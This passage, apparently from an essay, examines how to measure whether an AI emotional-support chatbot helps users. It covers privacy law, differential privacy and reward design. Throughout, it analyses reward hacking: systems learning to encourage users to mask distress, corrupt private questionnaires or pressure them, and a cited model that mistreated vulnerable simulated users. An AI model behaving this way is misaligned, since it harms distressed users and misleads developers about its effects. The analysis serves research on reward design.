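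Unlike BetterHelp, which allegedly broke a promise, Crisis Text Line had disclosed its data sharing, but critics still objected. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, doubted that people in a crisis could give meaningful consent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argued that commercial use of such messages is wrong no matter how thoroughly a company anonymises them. Board member Danah Boyd said she had been wrong to agree to the data sharing, but wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that it is still hard to say when a helpline may use one person's crisis to help others. A developer that trains a support system on its users' distress has to answer the same question, even if the data never leaves the company.

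### The rules in late 2026

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may not process data about someone's health unless an exception applies. For a support app, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent. A depression score is clearly health data, and a guess about a user's mental health from their messages probably is too.

The rules may loosen for other personal data. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would let companies develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without consent, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. At present a legitimate interest alone is not enough for health data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states also want to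 keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. That definition excludes written text, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the draft guidelines count voice, heartbeats and keystrokes as biometric. The rules could therefore cover an app that infers sadness from how a user types, but not one that relies only on what she writes. This gives developers a legal reason to prefer text, which is the easiest signal for a user to mask.

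The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, so a hospital couldn't use an app that infers from a nurse's voice that she is close to burning out. Outside work and education, such systems are legal but count as high-risk. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the draft guidelines put smartwatches that detect feelings from heart rate in this category. The high-risk rules will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

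Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required anyone who runs an emotion recognition system to tell people about it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act does not require the notice to include the reason for using the system, though data protection law may require the company to disclose other purposes.

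The United States has no federal law on AI therapy. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, but not most chatbots. The FTC can act when a company breaks its promises. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs.

State laws on AI therapy vary so much that lists of them disagree. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey from the maker of a mental health app, lists six states. Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont restrict AI therapy, Tennessee restricts only how companies advertise it, and Utah permits mental health chatbots under certain conditions. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine. Moen included only laws he could read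 in an official source, which may explain part of the difference.

Utah's law deals most directly with privacy. It bars companies from selling or sharing what users type and from using it to target advertisements, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The prohibitions Moen lists would not stop a company from training its own model on the messages. The National Law Review reports that licensed therapists in Illinois may not use AI to "detect emotions or mental states", so they couldn't use it to look for masked distress. But the Illinois law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

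### Leaving the data on the phone

Federated learning lets a developer train a model without collecting the raw data. The developer's server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone uses its stored data to calculate a change to the model and returns only that change. The server averages the changes, updates the model and repeats the process. A user's phone could link her March conversation to her June questionnaire without sending the server the contents of either.

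However, the changes can reveal something about the data behind them, and large language models are too big to train on a phone. A developer could instead train a small model that predicts outcomes, or have each phone return a single score. Federated learning also doesn't stop a husband from looking through the phone.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. The developer adds random noise so that every result is almost as likely whatever a particular user answered. Formally, take any two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's answer. For every set of possible results R, the procedure M that produces the result must satisfy

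P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 1, changing one person's answer makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

The most common way to achieve this for an average is the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one person could change the average, divided by ε. On a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, one person among n can change the average by at most 27/n. Laplace noise has a standard deviation of √2 times its scale, so

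standard deviation of the noise = √2 × 27 / (n × ε)

The table gives the result for ε = 1. For comparison, it includes the sampling error of an average, assuming users' scores have a standard deviation of 5.

| Users in the group | Noise added for privacy | Ordinary sampling error | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
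| 20 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The noise added to protect privacy has almost no effect on an average across 1,000 users, but across 20 users it is larger than the sampling error. Suppose those 20 users have recently had suicidal thoughts, and their average before noise is added is 12, when the developer had hoped for 10. There is about an 11% chance that the noise alone will bring the published average down to 10 or lower.

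Repeated measurement makes this worse, because each new result reduces privacy. If the developer wants ten weekly averages and a total ε of 1, each week gets an ε of 0.1 and ten times as much noise. On a 27-point scale, that noise is only 0.38 points for 1,000 users but 19 points for 20 users.

Merging the small group into a larger one would still hide the harm. If 20 of 1,000 users get worse by 5 points, the overall average rises by 0.1, which is less than the sampling error. A harmed group of this size is realistic, since Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to mistreat the 2% of simulated users who rewarded that behavior. The developer could raise ε to 5, which would cut the noise for 20 users to 0.38 points. But one person's answer could then make a result up to 148 times as likely, which is weak protection for people who may have the most to lose from exposure. Strong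 privacy for a small vulnerable group therefore makes it hard to notice that a system is harming them.

This assumes that users trust the developer with their real scores. If they don't, each phone can add the noise before sending anything, but the average for 1,000 users will typically be off by 1.2 points instead of 0.04, and the average for 20 users by 8.5. Adding noise on the phone or at the developer would not have prevented what the FTC alleged against BetterHelp, because a company that holds names and answers for other reasons can still share them.

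### Collecting less

Developers can also limit what they collect and how they use it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, serious situation. If a user says on Monday that they want to die and makes an ambiguous request on Thursday, the note can change how ChatGPT interprets the request. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time, which it doesn't specify, and does not use them for general personalisation.

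In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Errors matter more in these notes than in most because the user may never learn why ChatGPT has become so careful with her. The notes also can't help someone who has told ChatGPT nothing. OpenAI presents them as context for replies, not as a reward signal. They therefore show how little a system may need to remember to respond safely, but not how to measure whether anyone feels better.

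Morrin and colleagues propose a way to measure harm. Clinicians would report episodes in which they suspect a chatbot played a part, and invite the patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers would ideally link the transcripts to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm in health records. They would keep names separate from the data, collect as little as possible and work in a secure environment with strict access controls.

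This method collects a lot of private information from a few people instead of a little from everyone, and the donors know what they are giving and why. Health records also include some events that a patient wouldn't mention to a chatbot. But the method finds people through clinicians, so it would miss anyone who hid the problem from their clinician, and those who agree to donate may differ from those who refuse. Transcripts also describe mothers, partners and colleagues who haven't consented. Morrin and colleagues haven't built the system, and they acknowledge that it would need careful rules on consent and clinical responsibility.

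### Should a system look behind the mask?

People often hide distress for reasons that good support could address. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, most users had turned to AI partly to avoid burdening anyone, and someone who thinks of herself as a burden may worry about burdening a chatbot too. Hiding her distress may also not be her own choice. If training has taught the system to steer people away from painful subjects, a developer who respects her silence is respecting something the system caused. When someone's life is in danger, most of us would want a friend to press a little.

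A grieving person can still control a few things, and one of them is who knows about her grief. She may have opened the app to talk about something else for half an hour. If it tells her that her sleep data suggests she isn't fine, it may be right. But she never chose to tell it how she was feeling, and she may reasonably feel watched.

A detector's inference may also be wrong. Suppose 1,000 users say they are fine and 50 of them are hiding serious distress. A detector that catches 70% of the 50 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 950 will flag 35 people correctly and 190 incorrectly. Fewer than one in six flagged users would be hiding serious distress, even though this hypothetical detector is more accurate than any that Xu and colleagues tested.

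Asking a user about her distress seems much easier to defend than inferring it. A system can say that she mentioned the nights earlier, offer to talk about them or leave them alone, and accept her answer. This needs no sensor and leaves the decision to her. Using something she said last week, as safety summaries do, is more intrusive but still relies on what she chose to share. Inferring distress from her sleep or voice needs her specific agreement in advance, and even then the error rate is a good reason to respond with a question rather than an alert. Danger to life justifies more persistence, but mostly when she has given some sign of it, because predictions are so poor without one.

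The developer's need to measure masking doesn't change this. To find out whether a new version makes people hide more distress, the developer needs only a group estimate, which can be based on data from volunteers, so nobody has to confront an individual user with what she left out.

### When monitoring adds to the hiding

Users who know that someone is monitoring them may hide more, as soldiers did on forms that went into their records. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asks whether you would keep texting a helpline if it told you that your conversation would help build a customer service product. That is an argument rather than evidence, but people might choose milder words or stop wearing a watch during a bad week. State law may add to the fear of being referred, since Moen counts twelve laws on companion chatbots that require a procedure for referring users with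 suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

When users hide more of their distress, it looks at first like improvement. A developer who starts monitoring and launches a new version in the same week might credit the new version with the drop in shown distress.

A randomised trial avoids that mistake because both groups see the notice, but it becomes less sensitive when people hide more of their distress. Suppose people's felt distress is 8 with one version and 6 with a better one. If everyone hides a quarter of their distress, the measured difference is 1.5 points. If everyone hides half, it is 1 point, and the trial needs 2.25 times as many people, assuming the noise in the answers stays the same. People with the most to fear from disclosure, such as a parent in a custody dispute, will probably hide the most or leave, so their distress is likely to be the first that the trial fails to detect.

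Secret monitoring might produce more candid answers for a while, but it takes away users' choice, would often be illegal, and would give them good reason to stop talking if they found out. A better option is to give people less to fear by collecting less data, deleting it sooner and keeping it from anyone who could use it against them. If that brought the hidden share back from a half to a quarter, the trial would regain half a point of measured difference. That gain is about nine times the typical noise that differential privacy at ε = 1 would add to the comparison with 1,000 people in each group, but with 20 in each group the noise would be about 2.7 points, much larger than the gain.

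## Does combining signals close the gap or move it?

A developer who accepts the loss of privacy could combine a user's own ratings, her husband's impressions and her attendance at work into one reward. If the signals have different faults, their average should be more accurate than most of them alone. Averaging works well for random mistakes but fails when every signal is wrong in the same direction, as happens when someone hides distress from everyone who might report on it.

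### Independent and shared errors

Suppose J signals each estimate a user's felt distress, their errors all have a variance of σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and the errors of any two signals correlate at ρ on average. The error of their average then has a variance of

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging three signals cuts the variance to a third. If ρ is 0.5, averaging three signals cuts it only to two thirds, and even averaging a hundred leaves slightly more than half. Averaging can't remove that half because it comes from errors the signals share.

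Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap reduces accuracy when the raters are language models. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers. The task did not involve emotions, but developers of support systems use the same kind of judge.

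Many scores can also come from a single source. In TherapyGym, one AI judge supplies every skill score and safety check in the reward that Huang and colleagues used, so a mistake by that judge can affect them all.

Training makes shared errors more important than the formula suggests. A random error is as likely to lower a reply's score as to raise it, so it mostly averages out over thousands of conversations. A reply that misleads every signal gets a high score each time, and training makes it more common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed a simple form of optimisation, in which a system writes K candidate replies and keeps the one with the highest average score. Apart from any error that is the same for all the candidates, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

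√(2 × v × ln K)

where v is the variance of the average's error. With 32 candidates and σ² = 1, this limit is 0.26 for a hundred signals with independent errors and 1.87 for a hundred signals whose errors correlate at 0.5. The result assumes that extreme errors are rare, and it gives a ceiling rather than a forecast.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more optimistic result, proving that combining reward models reduces reward hacking as their average approaches the true reward. The two results are compatible. But if a woman hides her grief from her husband, colleagues and doctor, adding her sister-in-law's opinion may not bring the average any closer to how she feels.

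### Choosing sources whose biases differ

Psychiatric researchers have long had to make sense of informants who disagree. *A New Approach to Integrating Data From Multiple Informants in Psychiatric Assessment* (Kraemer et al., 2003) treats each report as a mixture of the characteristic being assessed, the context in which the informant sees the person, the informant's perspective, and random error. It recommends choosing informants whose contexts and perspectives differ, so that one informant's weaknesses offset another's.

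For the nurse who cries in the car park, averaging distress ratings from her husband and a colleague would work better than averaging ratings from two colleagues. If her distress is 6, but she seems 2 points better at work and 2 points worse at home, the colleague would rate it 4 and her husband 8, and the average would be correct. A second colleague would probably make the same mistake as the first.

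Now suppose she starts hiding her distress from both of them, and each rating falls by 3 points. The colleague says 1, the husband says 5, and the average is 3. The effects of work and home still cancel out, but the effect of hiding doesn't, because it lowers both ratings.

Kraemer and colleagues were measuring people, not training a system that could change the measurements. In training, what can change each signal matters as well as how each is biased. A husband and a colleague may have quite different biases at first, but if a chatbot persuades the nurse to keep her troubles to herself, both will rate her as doing better.

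### What a unit of effort buys

An invented example shows how this affects the choice of signals. A system can help a user, encourage her to mask her distress, or press her to keep functioning. Each action has a difficulty, which represents how hard it is for training to produce that behaviour. Higher scores mean she seems to be doing better.

| One unit of | Cost | Added to self-report | Added to informant's rating | Added to functioning |
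| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encouraging masking | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pressing her to keep functioning | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The return on each action is its gain in reward divided by its cost, and training will tend towards the action with the highest return.

| What the developer rewards | Return on helping | Return on masking | Return on pressing | What training favours |
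| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | Masking |
| Informant's rating | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Helping and masking equally |
| Functioning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Helping and pressing equally |
| Average of all three | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.17 | Masking |
| Average of informant's rating and functioning | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Helping |

Neither the informant's rating nor functioning is enough alone, but their average favours helping because helping raises both, while masking does little for functioning and pressing does nothing for the informant's rating. This is the best case for combining signals. Adding the self-report undoes this benefit because masking raises self-reports so easily, even though the self-report is the only signal that comes from the person whose distress matters.

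Suppose helping this user is harder and takes 3 units of effort, so its return falls to 0.33 under any weighting. If the developer uses only the informant's rating and functioning, the informant's rating must have at most a sixth of the weight to keep masking from having a higher return than helping. It must have at least a third to keep pressing from doing so. No weighting meets both conditions, and giving some weight to the self-report only increases the return from masking.

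The developer could instead reward the lower of the two gains, so that the system gets no reward for raising only one signal. One unit of effort on helping raises both signals by 0.33, but splitting that unit into 0.71 on masking and 0.29 on pressing raises both by about 0.36. Training would therefore favour a mix of masking and pressing over helping, and the user would learn to hide her distress and keep turning up for work.

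The minimum rule still has an advantage when helping costs 2, because rewarding the lowest of all three gains favours helping (0.5 against 0.36), whereas the plain average favours masking. The developer can also use it without knowing beforehand that the self-report is the weak point. But when the signals are noisy, the lowest score may be low only because a husband filled in the form after an argument.

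### When no weighting works

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when a scoring rule can encourage a chosen kind of effort. In their main example, a teacher wants students to study, but they can also cheat on the test or copy their homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most. If the grade is the average of the two scores, an hour of studying adds 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so studying raises the grade most even though it isn't the fastest way to raise either score.

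Their general result is that no rule can encourage an action if some mixture of other actions raises every signal at least as much with less effort. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the signals will encourage it. So if a developer has ruled out every weighted sum, a more elaborate formula won't help, provided that higher signals never lower the reward and raising at least one signal always increases it.

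In the invented example, matching one unit of help takes two units of masking, which raise the informant's rating by 1, and 0.4 units of pressing to make up the shortfall in functioning. Together these take 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 units of effort. Some weighting favours helping if it takes less effort than that, but none does if it takes more. The minimum rule has the same limit here, although it falls outside Kleinberg and Raghavan's definition because raising one of two tied signals doesn't change the reward.

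A new signal can raise the limit. Suppose the developer also measures whether the user has told anyone how she feels. Helping adds 1 to this score, and masking and pressing add nothing. If only helping could raise the score, giving it enough weight would favour helping however much effort it took. But the system might also be able to pester her into telling people before she is ready, which takes 1 unit of effort per point. Matching the scores from a unit of help without helping then takes 3.8 units of effort instead of 2.8. With the new signal, helping becomes the better choice for users who take between 2.8 and 3.8 units of effort to help. Those who take more may now face masking, pressing and pestering together.

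These numbers are based on the assumption that every unit of an action has the same effect. But more masking has no effect once a user shows no distress, and helping may get easier once she trusts the system. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for diminishing returns in the signals and find that this changes which weights work, but not whether any do. They also assume that whoever sets the rule knows how much each action raises each signal, and no developer knows this for masking.

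The example may also overstate how much helping raises the husband's rating, since he may rate his wife lower for a while after she confides in him. If a unit of help added only 0.5 to his rating, the equal average of his rating and functioning would be 0.375 for helping and 0.4 for masking. Weighting his rating at 20% and functioning at 80% would still favour helping, but the developer would have to know about the problem to choose those weights.

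The penalty for helping also differs between users. If it is 2 for someone with exam nerves and 3 for someone in mourning, the equally weighted average favours helping the first and encouraging the second to mask. The developer's overall results could still look good because more users have exam nerves than are in mourning.

### Goals outside the reward

Economists have studied similar problems in the workplace. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe an employee who divides her attention between several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

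In their model, the case for rewarding one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure, and a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some tasks can be measured well. A developer who can record whether a mourner goes to work, but not whether she is free to grieve, may therefore do better to reward attendance weakly than strongly. The comparison is imperfect because a teacher on a fixed wage may still care about her students, while a model with no outcome reward keeps the behavior it learned in earlier training.

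Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A developer could likewise train one model with outcome rewards to help with sleep routines and another without them to help with grief. But a bereaved woman who can't sleep would need both kinds of help in the same conversation.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things and a system whose reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one thing eventually means getting less of another. Under fairly general conditions, a system that pursues the rewarded goals for long enough leaves the person worse off than when it started.

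Their main example is a recommendation system with four goals: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose each score starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. If the reward covers only two goals, the system can raise those to about 7.1 each by letting the others fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1. If the reward covers three goals, they reach about 5.8 each and the total is 17.3. Adding the third goal to the reward reduces the damage, but the system still lets the fourth fall to zero.

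Emotional support may involve fewer trade-offs than this. A user who feels better often also talks more openly and gets more done. As long as these outcomes can all improve together, a reward that measures only some of them does little harm. The danger grows when the system has run out of easy ways to help and can increase its reward only by making something unmeasured worse.

Signals that measure a means to recovery, such as trust, carry a further risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can keep a system from pursuing the final one. In its main example, the system keeps receiving a twentieth of the full reward for as long as it stays at the intermediate goal. Reaching the final goal yields the full reward, but the system must then spend a long time elsewhere, so staying at the intermediate goal yields more on average.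 A support system with a small reward for trust might similarly keep a friendly relationship going and never risk raising the painful subject.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the system to leave everything outside the reward unchanged, which is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of what matters. The second is for the developer to keep revising the reward to cover whatever matters most at the time. Their guarantee for the second holds only if the system changes things slowly enough for people to respond. If it takes three months to learn that users are hiding more, the developer would have to train very slowly.

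In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the method revised the reward during training and had added 13 penalties for specific habits by step 195. One penalises inflated praise, such as calling an ordinary remark "powerful", and another penalises giving a formulaic reassurance before moving on to a question or next step. The second habit is close to the imagined reply that told a grieving woman she was strong and asked about her weekend. A grader can spot both habits in a transcript, but a policy might learn a less obvious way to change the subject. Similarly, the filters that Williams and colleagues tested sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

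### Experiments with combined rewards

The most detailed experiments combine reward models, which learn from people's preferences to predict how good a reply is. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random starting point and the sample of training text. They turned each into five reward models, then combined the reward models in groups of five.

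Combining reward models helped in one test, and it helped more when the models had less in common. A system wrote several summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the highest reward. When a single reward model chose the summary, a larger reward model preferred it to the original system's output 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models built on the same language model, and to 90% with five built on different language models.

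But all five reward models shared some errors. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Rewarding summaries for quality doubled their length, and rewarding them for factual accuracy made them shorter and less specific. All five models favoured these changes, so their average did too.

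The formula used to combine the reward models made little difference. The plain average usually performed best or close to it. Subtracting the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement between the reward models, did slightly better in some tests with smaller models. Taking the minimum was generally worse.

Those reward models learned from the same human preferences, so they had more in common than a husband and a step counter do. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a more varied group, averaging the judgements of four language models from different developers. The reward became less erratic during training, but the system still found tricks that scored well across the judges.

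Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five judges to choose among 32 answers to maths problems. The panel chose slightly better answers than single judges did on average and overstated their quality less, but no method reliably beat plain averaging. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the experiment could easily have missed small differences.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the idea behind the minimum rule. It trains a system against every plausible proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward, rather than guarding against the worst of a few known signals. This could discourage masking if one of those proxies scores lower when people hide more. But the developer would need to know roughly how well the proxies track felt distress, which is the original problem.

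Combining different kinds of signal can fail even when each one is accurate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a small model trained to give answers that are both correct and short. The combined reward kept rising as nearly all the answers became short and accuracy collapsed. The length measure was accurate, but the model could earn that part of the reward without solving the problem. Similarly, a support system could earn a reward for attendance without relieving any distress.

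*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same failure with a weighted sum of five scores covering correct answers, use of evidence, cost, redundancy and valid actions. Around step 1,302 of training, the scores for good behaviour were still rising while accuracy fell.

A developer could instead turn the most important score into a gate, so that the other scores count only if the reply passes it. In *MOCC-R1* (2026), which describes a counselling system, the reward for a reply's quality is

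safety × weighted sum of format, content, variety and empathy

Safety is 1 if the reply passes every check and 0 otherwise, so an unsafe reply gets no reward, however empathetic it sounds. This is stricter than TherapyGym, which deducts 0.1 for a safety failure. But a reassuring change of subject could pass every safety check. To block masking, the developer would need a check that passes only when the user really feels better, and there is no equivalent of a correct answer to compare against.

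### A penalty for disagreement

A developer could also look for masking directly, by comparing what a user tells the chatbot with what she writes in a private questionnaire. If she seems cheerful in the chat but reports a lot of distress privately, the system loses some of its reward:

reward = fall in public distress − w × (private distress − public distress)

Here w is the weight of the penalty, and the private and public scores are measured at the end. Suppose a user's felt distress is 8. At first she shows 6 in the chat and reports 8 in the questionnaire.

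| What happens | Felt distress | Public distress | Private distress | Reward, no penalty | Reward, w = 1 | Reward, w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 8 | 6 | 8 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| She hides more in the chat | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | −2 | −8 |
| She tells the chatbot everything | 8 | 8 | 8 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Her distress halves | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| She hides more in both places | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

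The penalty works as intended when she hides more in the chat but nowhere else. Without the penalty, the system gains 4 points compared with leaving her alone. At a penalty weight of 1 it gains nothing, and at a weight of 2 it loses 4 points.

At a weight of 1, though, the public score cancels out and the reward is just 6 minus the private score, so the developer has switched from the public score to the private one rather than combining them. At a weight of 2, the system gains 2 points if she tells the chatbot everything, even if she feels no better. That might encourage the system to ask a kind question about the nights, or to keep asking after she has said she would rather talk about something else.

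The last row shows the main problem. When she hides her distress in both places, the reports match and the penalty disappears. The system then scores higher than it would for halving her distress, and this advantage grows from 1 point to 3 as the penalty weight rises from 0 to 2. A larger penalty therefore increases the system's incentive to corrupt the private report.

A chatbot could influence a user's answers without having access to the questionnaire. It could mention that the company reads the answers, praise her for getting back to normal, or encourage her to think of a bad score as a failure. Keeping the formula secret would not prevent this, because a policy can learn from its rewards without seeing the formula. The developer could make the private report harder to influence by having a university send the questionnaire weeks later and promise not to share individual answers. Even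 then, under Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition, the penalty will favour helping only if distorting both reports takes more effort than helping.

A user's private and public scores can also differ because of random error, and a developer who penalises the size of the difference in either direction will count that error as masking. If an honest user's two scores each have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, they will differ by about 1.1 points on average. The system could reduce that penalty by getting the user to give the same bland answer every time. Comparing the average private and public scores of large groups avoids most of this problem, since random errors in both directions cancel out.

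No published study seems to have tested such a penalty on users' private and public reports. The closest evidence comes from penalties for disagreement between reward models, which rarely did much better than a plain average. Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement can't reveal a shared error. If every score shifts by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same, so only outside evidence can expose the shift.

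That outside evidence has to stay independent. A private questionnaire may catch distress that the chat misses partly because the system has never been rewarded for changing the answers. Once the answers affect the reward, training can teach the system to influence them too, and both reports may start to miss the same distress.

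## Should these signals train the system, limit it or only check it?

A developer who sends users a private questionnaire three months after they start has to decide how to use the answers. The developer could include them in the reward, require every version of the system to meet a minimum score, use them to spot-check a few users, or keep them out of training and use them only to judge the result. Even if the questions stay the same, this choice greatly affects how much the system can gain by distorting the answers.

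### One questionnaire, four uses

When the questionnaire score is the reward, lowering a user's reported distress from 3 to 2 earns as much as lowering it from 9 to 8, so training keeps pushing reported distress down no matter how well users already feel.

A minimum standard removes the reward for lowering reported distress further once a version has met it. If the developer penalises only versions whose users report an average distress above 5, a version at 4.9 gains nothing by making users hide more of their distress. But there is as much pressure as before to lower a score of 5.5, and making users hide their distress may be the quickest way to do it. Limits work better for conduct that a reviewer can check in a transcript, such as telling a user to stop taking her medication.

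In a random audit, a clinician might interview 2% of users, and the developer would penalise the system for any masking the interviews uncover. To cancel the gain from masking, the penalty has to be at least

penalty = gain from masking / (share audited × chance that an audit detects masking)

If masking earns 4 points, 2% of conversations are audited by interview, and an interview detects masking half the time, the penalty must be 4 / (0.02 × 0.5), or 400 points, to cancel the gain. Penalties this large and rare would make training erratic, and one mistaken interview could take 400 points from a conversation with no masking. Audits are more useful for estimating how much distress users of a given version hide, which takes a few hundred interviews and no penalty.

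A held-out questionnaire doesn't influence training, because its answers aren't used to calculate the reward. But the developer will still want to release whichever version scores best on it.

### How a held-out measure wears out

A developer might train 20 versions, compare them on the held-out questionnaire and keep the best. In this example, the versions' effects on distress have a standard deviation of 0.03, and their effects on how much people hide distress on the questionnaire have a standard deviation of 0.04. If the two effects are unrelated, the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.04²), or 0.05.

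The best of 20 will typically score about 1.87 standard deviations above average, a gain of 0.093. Real relief accounts for 0.03² / 0.05², or 36%, of that gain. The other 0.06 is masking, even though no version trained on the questionnaire. If the developer builds 20 new versions from each round's winner, the score will have risen by 0.47 after five rounds, of which 0.30 is masking. Retesting the winner on new users would correct for a lucky score but not for masking, because the new users would hide their distress too.

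This is still much slower than training, because a choice among 20 versions passes on at most 4.3 bits of information about the questionnaire (log₂ 20), while training can draw on millions of scores. The developer can slow it further by letting an outside body hold the questionnaire and report only whether a version passes, by limiting the number of attempts, and by replacing the measure from time to time.

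### Feedback to therapists

Clinics have faced a similar choice for two decades. Many regularly give patients a symptom questionnaire and show therapists the results. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies covering 21,699 patients. Symptoms improved by 0.15 standard deviations more with feedback than without it. Dropout averaged 20.9% with feedback and 24.5% without. Slightly fewer patients got worse with feedback (4.6% against 5.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

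Among patients who were doing worse than expected, the benefit depended on what therapists got with the score. It was 0.36 standard deviations when they also got tools for working out what was going wrong, 0.12 when they could compare the score with a typical recovery, and 0.04 when they got only the raw score.

The average benefit also varied with the outcome measure. It was 0.19 in studies that measured success with the feedback questionnaire itself and 0.08 in those that added a separate questionnaire. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, a later review (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024), suggests that patients may answer a familiar questionnaire in a way that looks good, or pay it special attention because they see it so often. If so, a small Goodhart gap can appear even when nobody rewards the therapist for the score. But the separate questionnaires may also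 have covered problems that the therapy did not target, and the difference only just reached statistical significance in an analysis that tested many such comparisons.

We can learn little from these results about rewarding an AI for the same scores. A therapist who sees a bad score can ask the client about it at the next session. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be to show it the score before the next conversation, much as ChatGPT is given safety summaries of earlier warnings. Nobody has shown that a chatbot would use the score well, and even therapists gained almost nothing from the raw score.

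### England's recovery targets

NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, uses its questionnaires for both feedback and targets. NHS England's *Service standards* describes the scores as a way to choose what to work on in the next session and to help people follow their progress. The government also wants 50% of eligible patients to "move to recovery", which Nuffield Trust's *NHS Talking Therapies (IAPT) programme* defines as scoring as a clinical case at the start of treatment but not at the end.

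Collecting scores at every session has clear benefits. *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England* reports that the service, then called IAPT, had outcomes for 97% of people who finished a course, defined as at least two sessions. Earlier services had outcomes for less than 40% and probably overestimated how well they were doing, because people with missing data tend to have done worse.

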